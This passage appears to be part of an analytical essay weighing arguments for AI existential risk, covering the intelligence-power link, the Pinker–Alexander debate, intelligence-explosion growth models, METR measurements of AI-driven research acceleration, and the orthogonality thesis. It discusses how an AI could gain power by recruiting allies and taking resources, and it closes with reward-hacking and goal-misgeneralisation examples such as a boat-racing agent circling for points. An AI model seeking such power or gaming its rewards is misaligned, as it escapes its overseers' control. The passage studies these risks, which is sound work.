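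Culture and intelligence are hard to separate. Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that human intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life in which people depend on knowledge and on each other. Plants and animals have defences fixed by evolution, such as poison or speed, and people get round them by reasoning, for example by driving a herd into a trap together or by removing a plant's toxins. A hunter needs intelligence to think of the trap, language to explain it and companions to drive the herd. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, has since become one of the best-known critics of the argument that AI is dangerous.

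### Money, bodies and allies

The most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. Klotz notes that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's income and occupational status, but inheritance and luck can still matter a great deal. Yudkowsky argues that all human minds lie close together on a much longer scale of intelligence, so small differences between people may not show what a large one would do. Proponents of the premise that greater intelligence brings greater power can use this to explain why intelligent people often lack power, but then they cannot also use the success of intelligent people as strong evidence for the premise.

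Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that greater capability does not by itself imply greater danger. They list several other conditions for AI acting on its own to threaten humanity's existence, including autonomy, access to the outside world and weak safeguards. A system with no internet connection, no money and no permission to act can do very little, however well it reasons.

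But intelligence can help an agent acquire these things. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had only a few hundred soldiers. He defeated the Aztec empire largely because he won over its local enemies, who supplied most of the fighting men. He also had steel, horses and the accidental help of smallpox, so intelligence alone doesn't explain his victory, but it does show that someone who arrives with few allies can find more. A machine might similarly recruit people who had their own reasons to help it, or pay them with money it had earned online.

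People may give a machine access that it did not seek. A company that wants an AI system to manage its payments has to let the system make payments, and a rival that refuses may fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fairly limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

So the need for resources gives people chances to intervene, though it does not break the link between intelligence and power. Governments and companies already hold most of the money, weapons and computers, and will have AI systems of their own. A machine would have to take resources from them or persuade them to share. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how the machine would do this, not just assume that it would find a way. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology rely heavily on limits on what systems are allowed to do.

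### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, publicly challenged Pinker to a debate about AI. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes an ending in which an AI exterminates humanity. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his objections in writing.

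Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, extrapolating from animals to dull humans, then to clever humans, and eventually to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that the ordinary sense of "intelligent" is enough for his argument. In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but knows of no good reason why it should do so just below the human level.

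Alexander also brings up Pinker's record. In 2022 both men took part in an argument about whether larger language models would overcome the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander correctly expected that they would, while Pinker guessed that they would not. Another of Alexander's examples is less fair, because Pinker said in 2023 only that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially", not that it would stop improving. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, Pinker admits in his letter that he underestimated language models.

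Alexander's more interesting reply is that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Alexander cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats and primates, and says that later work extended it to birds and to comparisons between species. He sees it in AI as well, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training for these tasks.

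The correlation between AI models' abilities does not show that the models have a single underlying intelligence, because any two things that increase over time will appear to be linked. A child's height and vocabulary both grow between the ages of three and twelve, but growing taller does not teach the child words. Developers have given each generation of models more data and computing power, which might improve many separate abilities at once. Alexander's argument does not need a single underlying intelligence. It requires only that the abilities keep rising together, so it would be weaker if one that mattered for gaining power, such as long-term planning, stopped rising with the rest.

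Even if Pinker is also right that intelligence has many dimensions, this does little to support his case. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post, makes the point by quoting a spoof paper which argues that machines can never be larger than people. A crane is plainly larger than a person, whether "larger" means taller, heavier or greater in volume. The comparison becomes unclear only when each is ahead on a different measure, as with a ladder that is taller than its owner but lighter.

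*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* disputes the stronger assumption that intelligence comes in equal units. Its targets include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who rated successive models from preschooler to smart high-schooler and extrapolated the trend to AGI by 2027. That kind of extrapolation does require equal units, but Alexander's claim that one model is more intelligent than another requires only a ranking, just as a cook can say that one curry is hotter than another without knowing by how much.

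Pinker published a much longer reply in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. She also asked "Smarter at what?", the most useful question about Alexander's fear of machines that are smarter than humans.

### Slow experiments

Alexander's correlations have no bearing on Pinker's claim that knowledge depends on experiment. A machine cannot discover a new drug's side effects by thought alone, however intelligent it is. Greater intelligence does not make cells divide faster or shorten a study that must follow patients for ten years.

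Better researchers can still learn more from the same number of experiments, because they choose more informative ones and notice what published results already imply. Machines could also run many experiments at once if they had the laboratories. They would still have to wait for results, so a machine that needed a new physical technology might depend on human laboratories for years.

Other fields involve little waiting. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code works, and a mathematician needs no laboratory. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If that result stands, it is impressive evidence of what machines can do in mathematics, but weak evidence of how quickly they could learn biology.

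Pinker's point is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could work everything out by reasoning alone. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that a machine could gain power through hacking or persuasion, where feedback comes quickly. Existing knowledge may be enough there, as it was for Cortés, who took power in Mexico without making any scientific discoveries.

### If machines are good at some things and bad at others

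*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, predicts that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at apparently obvious tasks. It argues that such failures do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system has broad abilities.

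Suppose machines remained worse than people at many simple things but became better than the best humans at research, strategy and persuasion. Pinker would then be right about intelligence, but the machines could still become very powerful. Carlsmith's argument allows for this because it only requires machines to outperform people at some tasks that bring power. The machines could pay or persuade people to do whatever the machines did badly. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for "human-level" AI before worrying.

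Some weaknesses would matter a great deal, however. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones in a way that a good human player would have noticed. A machine that was brilliant at strategy might have similar blind spots, and people might be able to use them to defeat it. But Pelrine learned the trick from another computer program, built to search for KataGo's weaknesses.

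The machines' power would also depend on which abilities they had. A system that led only in research would depend on people to build what it designed, and the power might go to its owners. One that led only in persuasion could gather followers but would have no new technology to give them. A system that led in research, strategy and persuasion could use each to offset limits in the others, for example by persuading a laboratory to run the experiments its plan required.

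## Whether machines will far surpass people, and how fast

No machine yet outperforms people at research, strategy and persuasion all at once. Those who expect one to do so usually believe that machines can match people, that machines can far surpass them, and that machines may get from the first stage to the second quickly. The case for the first two claims is fairly strong and rests on physics and a few striking examples. The third depends on how fast research gets harder as it advances, which nobody has measured well.

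### What physics allows

The human brain is proof that a physical object can do everything human minds do. Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that people should therefore be able to build something equivalent, though it might take centuries. If the brain is a machine, a sufficiently exact software copy of it would be intelligent too. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies that machines can ever match people has to believe either that brains do something no computer could reproduce or that the engineering will always be too hard.

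The case for going far beyond people starts from limits on brains that computers escape. Bostrom made much of such figures in *Superintelligence*.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A transistor switches billions of times a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
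| Size | About 1.3 litres, because it has to fit in a skull | A warehouse, or several |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of megawatts for a large data centre |
| Copying | Impossible | Routine |

A nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could send signals from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

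But a transistor does much less than a neuron, which combines signals from thousands of others. Some 86 billion neurons also work at the same time, so a computer that switches ten million times faster does not think ten million times faster. The brain is also far more energy-efficient. Still, the figures show that intelligence well beyond ours is possible. Computing is far from its physical limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use many thousands of times that.

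The number of AI copies that can run at once may matter more than how fast each one works. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors (2026), including Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many artificial researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by that figure gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers.

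### What happened in Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The following year its developer, Google DeepMind, trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, giving it the rules but no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won by 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

The program quickly surpassed human players, even though people had been studying Go for more than 2,000 years. This is good evidence that the human level is not a ceiling in Go, but much weaker evidence about politics or medicine. A computer can play millions of games of Go because it has the exact rules and can tell at once who has won, but nobody can run a country or test a drug that many times to see what works. Pelrine's victories over KataGo also show that a program can, on average, play far better than people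 and still have weaknesses.

Mathematics and programming are more like Go. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in both has come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Go is a poor guide to fields with slower feedback, such as biology, where machines may surpass people much later.

### Good's loop and its missing step

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion does not necessarily follow, even if machines do all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The machines' growing ability might only keep up with the growing difficulty, or fall behind it.

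The last step of Chalmers's argument goes from AI somewhat above the human level to AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) describes the reasoning as a simple induction, in which AI of any given level leads us to expect AI of the next level up, and so on without end. For the steps to add up to something enormous, they must not shrink. Chalmers saw this and relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

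A lot depends on the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an endless series of generations yields a total gain of only about 21%. Chalmers suggested that denying the thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 commentators on his paper focused on it.

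Even with the thesis, the induction does not establish how long a generation takes. For that one needs a model with time in it.

### A model of the loop

Economists who study innovation often use an equation like this one:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

A is the level of the software, R is the amount of research going into it, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The number a measures how much progress responds to extra research, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, a fixed team of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year, but if b is above zero, that percentage shrinks each year.

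While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do all of it, better software means more or better researchers, so suppose that R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R and ignoring constant factors gives dA/dt = A^(1+a−b). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(a−b). Each time A doubles, its growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^(a−b), and the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long.

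If a = 1 and b = 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If b = 1.25 instead, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take less than six years when b = 0.8, ten years when b equals a, and almost 25 years when b = 1.25.

Ideas get harder to find in all these cases, even the one where progress accelerates. Whether it accelerates depends on whether a is larger than b. In the accelerating case, the equation absurdly implies that software becomes infinitely good in less than eight years. Some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can work only so fast, so the equation has to break down at some point. It can describe a burst of growth but cannot predict where it will end.

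Chan and colleagues use the same equation with historical estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who looked at three subfields of AI research and found central values of a divided by b between 1.2 and 1.9. A ratio above 1 means that progress accelerates. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the subfields the 90% range extends well below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

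A value of 1.40 for a is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, when one would expect extra researchers to get in each other's way. With a set to 1 and the ratio of a to b unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which is still very fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers.

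### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that they have not supported. He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that we should consider it unlikely until someone supplies that evidence.

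Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a well-known example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes serious when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

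This shows that Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", but it is a weaker objection to the growth model. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with nearly five doublings of transistors. If chips could have done the research themselves, returns this high would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate, although better equipment accounts for some of the gain. Thorstad's example shows that b is above zero, but to rule out an explosion he needs b to be greater than a, and chips are a poor example of that.

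His better argument is that intelligence grows sublinearly. In games such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in playing strength, and the measurements below show something similar for AI models in general. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain helps research. A small improvement in ability might barely speed up research, or it might let a system take over a job it previously botched.

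Thorstad's other objection concerns bottlenecks. Suppose AI systems cut the time needed for nine tenths of the work in a research project to zero, while people still do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The project then goes ten times faster, and further improvements in the AI's share cannot speed it up any more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. In the model, making AI researchers cheaper to run eventually stops helping, because the tasks they cannot do limit the pace of research. Enabling them to do more kinds of task shrinks this bottleneck, so an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep taking over new tasks.

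Physical limits may also slow progress. Training a large model can take three months or more. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if these tests had to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests, and may get better at it.

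I. J. Good and his successors clearly should have given more evidence for their claims. But the claim Thorstad argues against is very strong. Two years of progress at several times today's pace would be enough to worry about, even though it would not meet his definition of a singularity.

### Measuring what AI can do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Horizons at first doubled about every seven months, and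 have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend continues, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets out to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

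The most damaging criticism is that the tasks behind the METR trend are too tidy. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work was messier, and the tasks AI could complete were much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is to be expected, because any benchmark that a computer can mark will favour work with a clear right answer. However, Naam's comparison contains little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

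The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and has recently been rising by about 14 or 15 points a year. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. This is the pattern Thorstad describes, in which exponential growth in inputs produces linear gains.

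AI companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Code is easy to count, but the share of research work is more relevant, though it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that its experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

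### Is the loop sustaining itself?

None of these figures shows whether AI is speeding up AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to calculate the threshold above which each improvement in a company's models would make the next one come faster, even if the company stopped adding staff and computers.

Under their condition, the loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1. The second is the number of index points gained from a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which is 6.5 if better software helps as much as more compute. The third is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional index point. Given the first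 two values, each point must increase research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points separating two other Claude models, one from February 2025 and one from February 2026, and got about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the 16 points. They also consider the fourfold estimate too high, and a twofold gain would mean only a little over 4% per point. But they think the value of a point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

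They add that AI might rapidly get better at work that is easy to check, such as improving algorithms, without improving much at anything else. Progress could also come in spurts, as AI perfects one part of the training process and is then held up by the rest.

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according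 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The estimate is fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot judge how much these problems matter and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, perhaps correctly, that publishing the details would have given others a roadmap for going faster, according to a statement carried by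 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A doubled pace also doesn't show that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold has been crossed, because the pace may double and then stop rising. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, which might be enough to cross the threshold if the whole company had sped up that much. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

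### Forecasts

METR's findings strongly influenced some forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already moved its forecasts to earlier dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected such a system in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said he also expects much faster progress within a year or two.

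It seems hasty to move a forecast by a year or more because of one report whose evidence is mostly secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself very worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Earlier forecasts, though, may have erred in the other direction. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A doubling at one company a year later does not prove these forecasts wrong, but it makes them look low.

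These forecasts are mostly about AI research, which AI companies know better than any other work and have strong reasons to automate. A system that could replace their researchers might still be unable to run a hospital, so it might not be an AGI.

### If there is no explosion

Carlsmith's argument allows until 2070 for someone to build the machines he describes, so it does not require an intelligence explosion. If METR's estimate of a 16-hour time horizon is right, and progress slows until the horizon doubles only once a year, it would still reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in seven years. If Naam is right that today's real figure is closer to one hour, it would take 11 years. Either trend could stop, and a long horizon on software tasks is not the same as skill at politics, but neither calculation depends on AI speeding up its own development.

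Speed matters more to some other versions of the argument. A very fast explosion could give one company or system a lead over everyone else, while a slow rise would probably leave many companies or systems with roughly equal ability. A fast explosion would also leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Someone persuaded by Thorstad can reject the idea that a single machine will far surpass the rest of the world within weeks, and should find MIRI's prediction less likely. They would still have to explain why machines that surpassed people over 30 years would be safe.

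## Whether an intelligent machine would have good goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This counters the argument that intelligent machines will be safe because a mind able to surpass people at everything else might also surpass them in wisdom, and so treat them well. The thesis is fairly easy to defend, but it is not enough to establish the risk. The risk also depends heavily on what goals developers' training methods actually produce, and there is now some experimental evidence about that.

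### What the thesis rules out

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Each point represents an agent, and Bostrom thinks nearly all of these agents are possible. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

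Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, much as a good street map is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a getaway driver. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception implies that intelligence guarantees good values.

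The thesis fits with the views of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about right and wrong and still have no desire to act on them. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

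He also separates intelligence from the fuller kind of rationality some philosophers have in mind. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be brilliant at arranging for all his painful operations to take place on Tuesdays. How well a machine plans matters for predicting what it will do, whether or not its goals make sense.

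### Possible minds and likely ones

In its weak form, the thesis says only that highly intelligent minds with bad goals are possible. Bostrom states in a note that he means logical possibility, and that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one chose. The weak form is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be good. It does not show that there is much to fear, because a possible outcome can still be very unlikely.

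The argument about risk depends on a strong claim, that developers are reasonably likely to build very capable systems with goals that are bad for people. Bales and colleagues report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that the goals of real systems will not be arbitrary, because human intentions, technical limits and training data will constrain them. This does not show that the goals will be good, but it means that facts about the range of possible minds cannot settle how likely bad goals are.

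Bostrom supports something like the strong form by arguing that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That was plausible in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing a machine's goals in code. It is less obvious today, because developers train systems on huge amounts of human writing, which expresses human values far more often than goals like counting sand.

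### Two senses of "intelligence"

The objection that Müller and Cannon raise, that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses, goes as follows:

1. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more.
2. One of those abilities is reflecting on goals. A person brought up to count sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop.
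3. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a goal that the agent does not question.
4. The two premises are therefore about different things, and nothing follows from putting them together.

The alleged mistake resembles the one in the old joke argument that feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Both premises are true only if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

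Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. AlphaGo, for example, is very good at Go but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the game.

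A dangerous Go program would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it could bribe its opponent or that it cannot win once someone has turned it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of these things would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which battles are worth fighting and may retreat from one to win the war. They think a machine would have to be like the general to threaten humanity, and that such a machine could also question its goals.

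### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals but disputes that it would change them. Suppose a machine's goal is to make the number of paperclips as large as possible, and something prompts it to consider whether it should care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

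He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it found unless the machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also denies that his view makes some thoughts arbitrarily off limits, because a machine can consider a claim without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject it. A machine that cares only about Go could likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", its intelligence would help it conclude that killing everyone was not bad in itself.

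If this is right, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine can look beyond the board because doing so helps it win, without questioning whether winning matters. Müller and Cannon's example of the general supports Häggström's view, since she gives up the battle to win the war but never questions the war itself.

Häggström therefore answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but he assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal by which it judges everything else. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine which did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is a little circular, because critics doubt that such goals can be stable. People may not have such final goals, and a machine trained on human writing might not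 have them either. It might have many conflicting inclinations, and reflecting on them could change its behaviour a good deal.

But Müller and Cannon would also need to show that reflection would improve a machine's goals. A machine that tried to make its values more consistent might drop either its cruelty or its kindness. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history, who had general intelligence, threatened a large part of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

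### Whether moral truths would motivate a machine

Some people expect a superintelligence that reflects on its goals to arrive at good ones. If there are objective moral truths, it might discover them as it discovers mathematical truths, and then act on them. Häggström points out that for this to happen, moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but thinks it likely enough to reduce the estimated risk somewhat.

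Parts of the combination are fairly popular among philosophers. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, in which case the true figure is probably lower.

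Dung argues that even if both views are true, they would not protect us. He gives the example of amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, without making sincere moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the truth of internalism would not have prevented the killing.

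An internalist could insist that a machine is not really superintelligent unless it grasps moral truth in the full sense, which includes being motivated by it. Bostrom answers that a machine might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still be superb at planning, and refusing to call such a machine superintelligent would not make it any safer.

Even a perfectly moral machine might not keep us alive. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*, that if total pleasure is all that matters morally, a superintelligence might have a duty to turn all available matter, including our brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure.

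The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest suggestion that I find no easy way for defenders of the strong form to dismiss.

Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations may be linked to learning to respond to facts, so that a system could not easily lose the first ability without damaging the second. This is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, but it would make highly capable systems with terrible goals less likely. Dung replies that Railton is describing an ability, whereas the thesis is about what an agent wants. The distinction is sound, but training might still tend to produce the ability and the motive together.

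### How training can produce the wrong goals

Many AI systems get their goals, if they have any, through reinforcement learning. The system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. He leaves open whether this would still hold for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

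Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy for it. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed reasonable, but it learned to steer the boat in circles and collect points repeatedly instead of winning the race.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Bales and colleagues give another example, in which researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to places with no monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. In training, a system that collected shields for their own sake would have behaved much like one that collected them only for safety, so both would have been rewarded about equally.

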